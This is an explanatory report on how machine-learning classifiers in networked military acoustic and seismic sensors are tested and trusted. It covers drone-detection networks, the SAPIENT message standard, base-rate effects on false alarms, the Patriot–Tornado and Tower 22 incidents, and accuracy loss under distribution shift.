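# Assurance of machine-learning classifiers in distributed military sensor networks

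## What is a distributed military sensor network, and what do its classifiers do?

A distributed military sensor network is a set of sensing devices that an armed force spreads over an area and links by radio or cable to cover more ground than one device could. The devices may be microphones, seismic sensors that pick up footsteps and vehicles through the soil, radars, cameras or radio receivers. Each device, called a sensor node (or an edge node in some standards), collects and processes its own data and reports the results to the network. A fusion node combines the reports of several sensor nodes into one picture, and a human operator sees it on a screen or tablet.

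In the First World War, armies listened for aircraft with horns and dishes, but they gave this up once radar worked. Drones have revived the practice. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) explains that low-flying drones stay below the radar horizon and small ones reflect too little energy for radar to detect them at a distance. Both still make noise. A century ago, a soldier with practised ears judged whether a distant hum was a bomber. A modern network uses a classifier, a program that takes in a stretch of sensor data and returns a label such as "drone" or "tracked vehicle". Engineers train the classifier on recordings with known labels instead of writing rules for telling a drone from a lawnmower. It is a learned component because its behaviour comes from this training, and it is hard to check because an inspector has no list of rules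 to read.

### From a passing drone to an alert

A hypothetical sensor node has a microphone on a telephone pole. When a drone with a petrol engine flies past a kilometre away, its sound takes about three seconds to reach the microphone. The microphone turns the changing air pressure into a voltage, which a sound card measures perhaps 16,000 times a second. These raw numbers are hard to classify, so the node's software cuts them into short overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. The classifier works from these quantities, which are called features. Side by side, they form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute beats the air 200 times a second, which produces evenly spaced lines at 200 hertz, 400 hertz, 600 hertz and so on. Wind appears as a smear, but a motorcycle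 also produces evenly spaced lines, which can make it hard to tell from a drone.

The model, often a small neural network, turns the spectrogram into one score per class, such as 0.82 for drone, 0.13 for motorcycle and 0.05 for background noise. Its designers have set a threshold, perhaps 0.7, below which the node sends no drone report. Here the drone score is above the threshold, so the output is the label "drone" with a confidence of 0.82. Engineers call this step edge inference because the trained model runs on the sensor node instead of on a distant server.

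The node then puts the label and confidence into a message with its identity number, the time and any information it has about the position of the sound's source. A single microphone can supply little information about position. Zhang Xin (张鑫, 2026), in *在战场需求的强力牵引之下，声学探测网络技术“重获新生”*, an article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper *PLA Daily*, divides acoustic networks by how much each node can do alone. Some networks use a few capable nodes with several microphones each. Each node finds the direction of a sound by delaying and adding its microphones' signals. Other networks use very many cheap nodes that can do little individually, and the network depends on combining their reports.

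The fusion node combines the message with those from other nodes. If nodes along a valley report "drone" one after another, the fusion software links the reports into a track, which the operator sees as a line moving across a map. The operator has not heard what the microphone picked up and sees, at best, a label with a number beside it.

Such a label can be the result of detection, classification or identification, which news reports tend to conflate. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification puts it in a category, such as drone, helicopter or lorry. Identification establishes its specific type or whose it is. Identification matters a good deal on NATO's eastern border, where, as Kaszeta notes, Ukrainian drones have allegedly strayed into Lithuania after Russian electronic warfare confused or diverted them. A correct label of "drone" does not establish whether the drone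 is hostile, and two aircraft with similar engines may sound much alike.

### Why the model runs on the node

The nodes classify sound themselves, although sending it all to one large computer would be simpler in some ways. The most obvious reason is bandwidth. A microphone sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample produces 256 kilobits a second, so 14,000 microphones would produce about 3.6 gigabits a second, day and night, nearly all of it wind and traffic. A 200-byte report is 160 times smaller than one second of audio from one microphone, and a node sends one only when it has something to report.

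Delay is another reason to classify sound on the node rather than stream it elsewhere. Sound from a drone three kilometres away takes about nine seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves about 440 metres in that time. This delay is unavoidable, which makes any further wait on a congested link more harmful. If an enemy jams the radio link, a network that depends on streamed audio receives nothing to classify, whereas a node with its own model can keep classifying, store its reports and send them when the link returns. Classifying on the node can also save power, because a radio that transmits all the time drains a battery quickly. Computation also drains the battery, so the models on such nodes are usually small.

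The microphones in an acoustic network emit nothing, which helps them resist electronic warfare, but the radios that carry their reports do emit and lack that protection. Writing on these networks often attributes the microphones' resilience to the whole system. For example, *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a lessons-learned paper from NSATU, the NATO command that coordinates aid and training for Ukraine, describes the systems as resilient to electronic warfare because they only receive sound.

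Short reports also spare human operators from watching raw feeds. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)* (Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, 2016) cites research finding that people who watch a wall of screens begin to miss events or react late after 20 to 30 minutes. But most of the evidence stays on the node, so the rest of the network usually has nothing that would reveal a wrong label.

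### SAPIENT: one message format for unlike sensors

Thomas and colleagues were describing the first demonstration of SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), a British architecture. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, has been developing it since 2013 to give military sensor networks a common format. These networks are heterogeneous. Their sensors work on different physical principles and come from different makers, their models were trained on different data, and some devices are years older than others. Without a common format, engineers must write a new connection for each pairing of sensor and control system.

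SAPIENT divides the work between sensor nodes and a fusion node. Each sensor node processes its own raw data, adjusts its own settings, such as zoom or transmit power, and sends out its conclusions. The fusion node combines those conclusions, assesses the threat and assigns tasks, such as watching an area or looking for vehicles. In the original concept, each sensor node has exactly one type of sensor, so that all fusion happens in the fusion node. Sensor nodes do not routinely stream raw data, but the fusion node may request a small image of a particular detection to show the operator.

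The nodes in a network can be very different, as in the demonstration Thomas and colleagues describe, which guarded a base against intruders. A thermal camera from Durham University reported a target's position and recent path, the probability that it was human, and probabilities for what it was doing, such as loitering or climbing. A radar sorted objects into vehicles and pedestrians, and sorted vehicles further by size and number of wheels. A laser scanner measured shapes to within a centimetre, but was reliable only up to 30 metres. Each node had its own list of classes and its own way of calculating confidence.

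The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) defines the messages that such nodes exchange. The five main kinds are registration, status report, detection report, alert and task. Every message begins with the sender's identity number and the time, and may name a destination. A detection report adds as much about the object as the sensor can supply, typically its location and its class with a confidence, and since the 2023 version also its velocity. It can also link to a snapshot. Software between the sensor and the fusion node checks that the report is valid and stores it in a database. The fusion node reads the database and returns fused tracks and alerts, and the operator's display reads the same database.

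Before any of this, a node has to register. It lists what it can detect, track or classify and declares its error characteristics, including its detection and classification performance in each of its modes. This may be the most interesting message for anyone judging how far to trust the network, since the fusion software can weigh a report by the declared quality of its source. But the figures come from the supplier. Dstl's guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* offers a free program that tests whether a component's messages comply with the standard, and suppliers certify their own compliance, as sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* reports. A sensor that classifies objects inaccurately could still pass, because the program tests its messages and not its accuracy.

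The British Standards Institution published the specification as BSI Flex 335 in July 2023. Version 2.0, published on 31 March 2024, supports layered networks that match military chains of command, nodes on moving platforms, and class lists that a node supplies when it connects (Dstl, *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard*, 2024). A BSI Flex is a quickly produced, provisional document, and the accompanying code repository, *SAPIENT Proto Files*, warns against treating it as a full British Standard.

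NATO tested the SAPIENT format at a counter-drone exercise in November 2021. According to Dstl's *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems* (2022), it supported more than 70 connections between systems and joined 17 sensor modules from different vendors to 7 decision modules, some of them with no integration work. These figures show that one maker's fusion node could read another maker's labels, but not how often the labels were right. The Ministry of Defence has adopted SAPIENT as its counter-drone standard, but its status in NATO was still unsettled in 2026. In *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, Dstl writes that NATO "will be adopting" it as the basis of a standardisation recommendation, which members are free to ignore. sUAS News instead describes an evaluation for a standardisation agreement, which is stronger and which nations ratify. Dstl is closer to the process, so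 its account is probably more reliable.

In the guidance, Dstl also acknowledges that AI at the edge can produce false alarms, inconsistencies and errors, and gives this as the reason the network needs fusion. Whether fusion removes those errors depends on how often the sensors make the same mistakes.

### Networks in use and on trial

The largest known network of this kind is Ukraine's Sky Fortress. According to General James Hecker, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe and Africa, it began when two engineers in a garage fixed a microphone and a mobile phone to a six-foot pole (Defense One, *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones*, 2024). It had about 9,500 sensors in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* put the number at 14,000 in mid-2025, and Kaszeta gives 14,000 to 15,000 for November 2026 but cautions that this figure is alleged. Each sensor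 costs between 400 and 1,000 dollars, and crews mount them on radio towers and telephone poles.

Purpose-built processors have since replaced the phones, and the hardware had reached its third generation by mid-2025, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026). A network that grows in this way probably has devices of different ages operating together. Public accounts do not make clear how much of the classification happens on the pole and how much in the central computer.

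The best-known evidence for its performance is a single episode. Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian engineers have created a network of nearly 10000 acoustic sensors* reports that Hecker said in 2024 that, thanks to the sensors, Ukraine had shot down 80 of 84 drones about three months earlier. In January 2026 NSATU listed the figure under successful field tests, in a paper that disclaims being NATO's position, acknowledges help from AI in the drafting, and cites press articles as its sources, including Defense One. In November Zhang described the episode as confirmed by a NATO assessment and added that the network had tracked all 84 drones. These accounts all trace back to one general's remark. Even if the figure is accurate, it is an interception rate, which depends on gunners and radar as well as microphones, and it does not measure false alarms.

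Other parts of Zhang's account are better supported. The figure of 14,000 nodes and the price range agree with Ukrainian reporting, and the Lithuanian trial is real. Two other numbers deserve less weight. Zhang says acoustic networks helped to track about 20% of targets entering Ukrainian airspace in 2025, and credits this to Ukrainian official media without naming the report. The claim that Ukraine plans more than 30,000 nodes has no source.

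Lithuania signed a contract for Sky Fortress in June 2026 and is testing it in one region. The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, told reporters that if the test goes to plan, the network will cover as much of the country as possible, according to Lrytas' *Ministras* (2026). The Lithuanian version picks up radio signals as well as sound. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania tests Ukrainian SkyFortress drone detection system* (2026), citing a ministry statement of 2 October, reports that the contract includes libraries of acoustic and radio signatures, built from unclassified data, which the system can match with the signals it receives. It also reports that the test will assess how well the system detects and identifies low-flying unmanned aircraft in Lithuania.

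Russia has several systems at different stages. The research centre Ushkuinik showed one called Pauk ("Spider") in September 2026. Drones drop some of its sensors by parachute, and these transmit from the ground or from trees. Each repeater collects data from 30 sensors. A developer recommended placing the sensors in three rows 200 metres apart, so that successive reports show a drone's path (a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cross all three rows in eight seconds). Sputnik Brasil's *Centro científico russo apresenta sistema acústico Pauk* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, calls this an experimental line, whereas Zhang writes that the centre had announced mass production. The state agency's more modest description is more believable. It is also unclear whether Pauk can yet tell one type of drone from another. The centre's director described this as a future capability, while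 the developer said the layout already makes it possible.

A simpler Russian sensor, Ukho ("Ear"), is in use in the Belgorod region and in occupied Donetsk. Mikhail Tikhonov (Тихонов, 2026) reports in *В России стали применять систему "Ухо" для обнаружения дронов "Лютый"* that its maker claims a range of 4 to 5 kilometres for long-range drones with combustion engines and 300 to 500 metres for small FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Zhang gives a similar range, 150 to 450 metres, for Sky Fortress against some small drones.

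These ranges give a rough idea of how much of a country a network can cover. Ukraine has an area of about 600,000 square kilometres, so each of 14,000 sensors would have to cover about 43. If a microphone picks up a petrol engine at 4.5 kilometres, it covers about 64 square kilometres, and neighbouring sensors' areas can overlap. If it picks up a small electric drone only at 450 metres, it covers about 0.6 square kilometres, and the whole network would cover about 1.5% of the country. The same sensors could follow Shahed-type attack drones across most of Ukraine and miss small electric ones almost everywhere.

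The US Army's work is at the trial stage. *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in Tan-Tan, Morocco, in which a small ground robot carried six unattended sensors and slid them off rails onto the ground. The Army has not made clear how these sensors work, but their size and shape would suit either a radio receiver or a microphone.

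### Warning and cueing

Trevithick points out that data from such sensors could cue, or direct, better sensors and also weapons. A sensor used only for warning sends people to shelter or prompts an operator to look at the sky, and if the report is false, people lose sleep and some trust in the sensor. A sensor that cues a weapon helps determine where the weapon points. Sky Fortress falls between the two. It sends a drone's expected route to a tablet, and a gun crew, whose gunner needs only six hours of training according to Hecker, drives out to shoot but can still look before firing.

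The Ukrainian gun turret described in the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) goes further, with software that detects, tracks and engages drones autonomously. SAPIENT can link weapons too. In Marshall and colleagues' specification, the fusion node generates most tasks itself, but an operator can override it where controlling a weapon may require a human. A classifier with an error rate low enough for an air-raid warning might still be unfit to aim a gun.

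### The terms for performance and trust

Two numbers describe how often a classifier is right. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it reports as targets. If the invented microphone has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it reports 90 of every 100 drones that pass, and reports 5 of every 100 motorcycles, chainsaws and gusts as drones. Harmless sounds usually far outnumber drones, so even a 5% rate can produce many false alarms. Lowering the classifier's threshold raises both rates. The detection rate therefore depends on the threshold as well as the device, and the threshold can change after testing. For example, a SAPIENT fusion node can command a sensor with too many false alarms to reduce its sensitivity, according to sUAS News.

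Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a node is well calibrated, about 80% of the reports it marks 80% are correct. This matters in a heterogeneous network, where the fusion node may receive "drone, 0.8" from two manufacturers' sensors when one is correct eight times in ten and the other five times in ten.

These figures mean little without the conditions in which they were measured. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work and in which its developers or testers have shown that it does. These might include certain types of drone, a given range, wind below a certain speed, and farmland but not motorway verges. Sky Fortress was developed in Ukraine against Shahed-type drones. Lithuanian forests, roads and weather may fall outside the conditions in which it has been shown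 to work, which is a sound reason to begin with one region.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The usual way to present it is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. For the Lithuanian trial, the claim might be that the network gives air defenders timely warning of low-flying attack drones, with few enough false alarms that they keep believing the warnings. Narrower claims would support it, covering detection at a given range, false alarms per night and behaviour when the link fails, each with its own test results. Results from one region in autumn would support the claim only for that region and season. To extend it to the whole country in January, someone would have to argue that the differences do not matter, or measure them.

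## What happens when a classifier is wrong?

An acoustic node that only has to choose between "drone" and "no drone" can make two kinds of mistake, missing a drone or raising a false alarm. A node with more classes can also report the wrong one, such as calling a helicopter a drone. A network that also tries to identify whose aircraft it has detected may mistake a friend for a foe, or the reverse. The harm of a mistake depends heavily on what receives the output.

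| Error | The output warns people | The output cues another sensor | The output feeds a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed target | Nobody takes cover | The camera stays pointed elsewhere | The weapon does not fire |
| False alarm | People shelter for nothing and may believe the next warning less | The camera spends a few seconds on a motorcycle | A crew wastes ammunition and may hit a bystander |
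| Wrong class | The warning comes too early, too late or for the wrong area | The camera searches at the wrong height or speed | The crew picks an unsuitable weapon |
| Friend taken for foe | People shelter from their own aircraft | The camera follows a friendly aircraft, and its operator may spot the mistake | The weapon kills a friendly crew |
| Foe taken for friend | Nobody takes cover | The camera moves on to other work | The weapon holds its fire |

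Classifier errors do the least harm in cueing, because the second sensor can often correct the first. If the first sensor misses a target, however, the second receives no cue and cannot correct the error.

Missed targets are also hard to notice at the time. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. when a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38. They took off their helmets, and about 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of their headquarters. The Army found that no radar or other defence had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. The account mentions no learned classifier, but it illustrates how a mistaken all-clear can leave people worse off than no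 announcement.

Friendly forces still shoot at each other. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describes an American pilot who ejected after Kuwaiti friendly fire and lost another jet to an Iranian missile about a month later. KSL's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* reports that in December 2026 the US military attributed the loss of an F-16 to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The phrase does not specify whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

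### Why most alarms can be false

The invented node from the previous section has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. How much its alarms can be trusted also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are drones. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a drone.

Of 1,000 events, one is a drone, and the node reports it 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 true alarms on average. The other 999 are motorcycles, chainsaws and gusts, and the node reports 5% of them as drones, which gives about 50 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

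(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%. This is Bayes' rule, and a better microphone hardly changes the result. If the node detected every drone, the figure would rise only to 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would lift it to about 15%, and for an alarm to be right half the time the rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The base rate matters just as much. During a raid, when perhaps one event in ten is a drone, an alarm from the same unimproved node is right two times in three. An alarm multiplies the odds of a drone by 18 (90% divided by 5%) whatever the base rate, so when drones are very rare, the odds remain low even after an alarm.

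Something similar happened with the Patriot surface-to-air missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that in 30 days Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. In two incidents, Patriot units also fired at coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. That is about one sortie in 20,000, an error rate so low that a peacetime trial might never reveal it. The rate per observation was lower still, because the board estimated that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

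In practice, the base rate is often unknown. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, quotes Cory Siskind, whose company sells drone-tracking software to the US Air Force. Siskind says the head of US Northern Command has put drone incursions at military installations at one to two a day, but could not say whether the problem was growing or more systems were detecting it. Siskind also describes officers on recent deployments logging sightings by hand in spreadsheets. Siskind has a product to sell, but if the description is right, many bases lack the records needed to work out how often an alarm is true.

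### From one node to thousands

Adding nodes increases the number of alarms without changing the share that are true. Suppose each node picks up 100 events a day that are loud enough to classify. One node produces about five false alarms a day, which a guard could tolerate. A trial with ten nodes produces about 50 a day.

A network the size of Ukraine's Sky Fortress, with about 14,000 nodes, would have to classify 1.4 million events a day. At the same rates, it would produce around 1,260 true alarms and 70,000 false ones, or nearly 50 false alarms a minute. Many of the true alarms would be duplicates, since one drone flies past many microphones. To limit the network to one false alarm an hour, each node's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0017%. In practice, the fusion software waits for several nodes to agree, which helps only to the extent that they do not all make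 the same mistake.

A small trial can make a classifier look more usable than it will be in the full network. Buyers also can't see this problem from a false-alarm rate given as a percentage, so the number of false alarms per day across the whole network would be more useful to them.

### When an alarm is worth raising

An alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 may still be worth raising, depending on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real target, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed target. If the system raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

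(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss.

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides gives C_false < *p* × (C_false + C_miss), and so the rule is to raise an alarm when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose the output sounds a siren in a village. A few hundred people lose half an hour of sleep if the alarm is false, and a missed drone may kill some of them. If the villagers judge a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sounding the siren is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The node's alarm is right 1.8% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the siren should sound.

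If the same node, with its classifier unchanged, is connected to a gun that fires without further checks, a false alarm may bring down a friendly helicopter, while a miss lets through one drone that another gun might still stop. If the false alarm is nine times as bad as the miss, an alarm must be at least 90% likely to be real to justify firing. An alarm on a quiet night falls far short of that threshold, and so does one in the middle of a raid, at 67%.

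The *p* in the rule must be the real probability, including the base rate, and the confidence in a node's report may differ from it. Suppose engineers trained the model on recordings of which half were drones, and its confidence is well calibrated for that mixture. A report marked 0.82 then corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1 that the sound is a drone. Where only one event in 1,000 is a drone, the same sound has a probability of about 0.5%, which is below even the siren's 1% threshold. If a software engineer compared 0.82 with that threshold, the siren would sound anyway.

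The 0.7 confidence cut-off in the previous section's example saves bandwidth, but it applies to every downstream user, including a warning service that could have used the weaker reports. If one network is to serve both sirens and guns, its nodes should send weak detections too, and the users who bear the consequences of errors should set the cut-off.

The rule requires someone to weigh lost sleep against lost lives on a single scale, a judgment that belongs more to commanders and governments than to engineers. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the hundredth in a week does more damage than the first because by then people have stopped going to the shelter. Finally, it allows only two choices, when waiting a few seconds and looking again is often a third.

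### The Patriot and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited before firing. The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

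The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile by comparing its flight with programmed criteria. These were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry held that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq actually had.

A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), also failed. The battery sent the aircraft a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but it did not have the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

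The battery also had poor communications because its equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which did have voice and data links. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing links may also explain why the battery lacked the codes. In the British account, the problem was equipment that had not arrived. The Defense Science Board saw a general weakness, writing that the links between American air defence systems, and their ability to match one another's tracks, were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

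The crew had about one minute to act. They followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ivor Caplin, the junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the IFF failure among several (Caplin, 2004).

Neither inquiry attributes the error to a learned classifier, and the criteria described in the British account were programmed. The investigators could therefore examine the criteria and judge them too broad, which was easier than having to find the same fault in a learned component by testing.

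### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the sleeping quarters of Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. Early accounts disagreed about why nobody had stopped it. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two anonymous officials who said the defenders may have confused it with an American drone returning to the base. About a week later, The Intercept (2024) reported a preliminary finding that the base had never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for an antiquated radar.

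The Army's full investigation supports neither version. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army had withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5:31 a.m. a screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and their surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object or ordered people to take cover, and the explosion came four minutes later. The American drone contributed by drawing the team's attention, but the team did not mistake the attacker for it.

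The soldiers on watch, however, told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. It is unclear whether either object was the drone.

There is again no sign of a learned classifier in the Tower 22 case. The investigators listed among the contributing factors that the base's radars did not classify objects as drones at all, and higher command had turned down a request for a radar better at detecting them. A working classifier might have drawn the crew's attention back to the right track, so operating without one also carries a risk of error.

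Because a missed attack would have been far worse than a false alarm, even a small probability of attack justified the order to wake 350 people. An intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had warned of militia plans to attack American forces in the area. Waking everyone for an unidentified object that turned out to be a bird would have been a nuisance, but in a real attack, four minutes was long enough for many of them to reach a bunker.

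### Too little trust and too much

An operator who dismisses all of the invented node's alarms on a quiet night without looking will be right about 98% of the time. Each correct dismissal makes the next one easier. Engineers call this alarm fatigue, and it lowers the performance of the whole system even though the classifier hasn't changed. If operators act on only half of the alarms, a 90% detection rate becomes 45% in practice.

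The evidence from Tower 22 fits this pattern but does not prove it. A crew used to seeing birds on the radar will tend to interpret a new track as a bird. But the findings described by The Washington Post list distraction, poor training, confusion over who could give orders and "cumulative exhaustion" as causes, and do not mention a history of false alarms. The Army shortened the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders and added training. These measures may keep a crew alert for longer, but they do not reduce the number of birds that appear on the radar.

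The evidence for over-trust is firmer, because in the Patriot's case it was official policy. The Ministry of Defence found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board reached the same view of the American training and described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic. It added that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, since most fast objects coming towards a battery would then be missiles and hesitating could be fatal. In Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so the crews had learned to trust the system more than the base rate of real missiles justified.

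The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This is sensible, but a person needs time and some independent information to correct a machine. The missile crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, a symbol on a screen and an unanswered radio challenge, and both the symbol and the lack of a reply suggested a threat. An operator who sees only "drone, 0.82" is not much better able to catch an error. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, so that a fault would be found before a missile crew had to guess why the aircraft had not replied.

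## How accurate are classifiers on small sensors, and what changes their accuracy?

The invented node's detection rate of 90% is a fair figure for a good classifier on a good day. In published tests, classifiers for small sensors have put between about 80% and 99% of samples in the right class when the test conditions matched the training conditions. The same kinds of model often did far worse after a change of weather, site or microphone. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. It can happen even when every target belongs to a class the model already knows. (Targets of an unknown class are a separate problem.)

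### Accuracy in matching conditions

Most studies report accuracy, the share of all samples that the classifier labels correctly. The figure means little without the number of classes. The survey *Intelligent Traffic Monitoring Systems for Vehicle Classification* (2019) reports an average of 96.3% for acoustic classification of two military vehicles, where guessing would score about 50%. In a University of Twente thesis, *Vehicle detection and classification using passive multi-modal sensing and TinyML*, Jelsma (2024) combined seismic, acoustic and magnetic sensors and reached 87% on military vehicles at 100 metres. The two results are not directly comparable because the vehicles, distances and ground differed.

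A test can also be too easy. Researchers usually cut long recordings into samples of a few seconds and keep some for testing. If the test samples come from the same afternoon as the training samples, a network can score well by picking up on that afternoon's wind or one microphone's hum. *The Methodological Pitfall of Dataset-Driven Research on Deep Learning* (Wang, Kara and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that beat a traditional classifier on the test data but failed in deployment, even though the researchers had taken the standard precaution of keeping their training, validation and test data separate.

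### Why the same vehicle produces different signals

The air or ground alters a vehicle's sound or vibration before it reaches a sensor, and other nearby sources add noise to the signal.

Doubling the distance to a sound source cuts the energy that arrives to about a quarter. Air also absorbs high pitches faster than low ones, so the spectrogram of a distant drone keeps the lowest lines but loses the upper ones that might distinguish it from a motorcycle. Speed shifts the lines too, because a faster engine produces higher tones and the drone's motion changes their pitch through the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as it passes. At 50 metres a second, a 200-hertz propeller tone reaches the microphone at about 234 hertz as the drone approaches and about 175 as it leaves.

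Wind gusts pushing on a microphone produce a low rumble that can mask a drone's lowest tones. Wind also bends sound, so the same drone may be audible from much further away on one side than on the other. Wind affects seismic sensors much less, and burying them protects them from rain and snow, according to *Vehicle Classification Based on Seismic Signatures with Weighted Intrinsic Mode Functions* (2019). But their readings depend on the soil. Loose sand absorbs vibration within a short distance, firm ground carries it further, and buried layers strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. A geophone, the usual seismic sensor, also responds differently if it sits loosely in the ground.

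Background noise is a harder problem for acoustic and seismic sensors than for cameras. A car looks much the same in a photograph whatever road it is on, but sound and vibration from a target and its surroundings reach the sensor as a single signal (Kimura, Li and colleagues, *VibroFM*, 2024). For example, a generator's tones can overlap with a vehicle's.

The microphone affects the recording because each model amplifies some pitches more than others. Its height also matters, because sound reflected off the ground arrives slightly after the direct sound and cancels it at certain pitches. Even nodes of the same design vary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, compared eight at one site and found visible differences in recorded energy after correcting for distance.

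### Vehicle classifiers at a new site

The University of Illinois and the US Army Research Laboratory have been working on vehicle classifiers that stay accurate when the sensors move. The Army also sought outside help, and NSIN, a Pentagon innovation office, offered a $90,000 prize pool for robust algorithms that classify ground vehicles by sound and vibration (NSIN, 2023).

The Illinois group pre-trains its networks on unlabelled recordings, which are easier to collect than labelled ones because nobody has to note which vehicle is passing. Its method, introduced in *FOCAL* (2023), makes altered copies of two-second samples of sound and vibration, for example by stretching them in time or changing their loudness. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that copies of the same sample get similar lists and different samples get dissimilar ones.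 Because the microphone and the geophone recorded the same moment, training also makes one part of their lists similar, to represent what both picked up, and reserves another part for what only one did. Engineers then freeze the network and train a single final layer on labelled samples from the new site, a step called fine-tuning. An ordinary supervised network learns everything from the labelled samples.

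Kimura, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficiency and Robustness of Vibration-based Foundation Models for IoT Sensing*, compared the two approaches at an outdoor research facility that had supplied none of the pre-training data. They drove four vehicles past four sensor nodes: an off-road buggy, two kinds of ground robot and an ordinary car. The first day was quiet. On the second, they used the same vehicles and sensors, but five or six other research groups were at work, people walked and talked near the sensors, generators ran and the wind was strong. Kimura and colleagues used two network designs, Swin and DeepSense, and trained or fine-tuned every network on quiet-day samples only.

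| Network | Quiet day, all labels | Noisy day, all labels | Quiet day, 1% of labels | Noisy day, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, supervised | 98.4% | 54.5% | 36.6% | 28.4% |
| Swin, pre-trained | 95.3% | 66.4% | 83.1% | 55.5% |
| DeepSense, supervised | 96.8% | 67.7% | 52.5% | 46.9% |
| DeepSense, pre-trained | 93.3% | 65.6% | 80.8% | 61.0% |

Pre-training clearly reduces the number of labelled samples a classifier needs. With 1% of the labels, the pre-trained Swin network was right more than twice as often on the quiet day as the supervised one. It is less certain that pre-training protects against noise. With all the labels, it raised Swin's accuracy on the noisy day by 12 points, but DeepSense did slightly better without it, and all four networks lost between 28 and 44 points from the quiet day to the noisy day.

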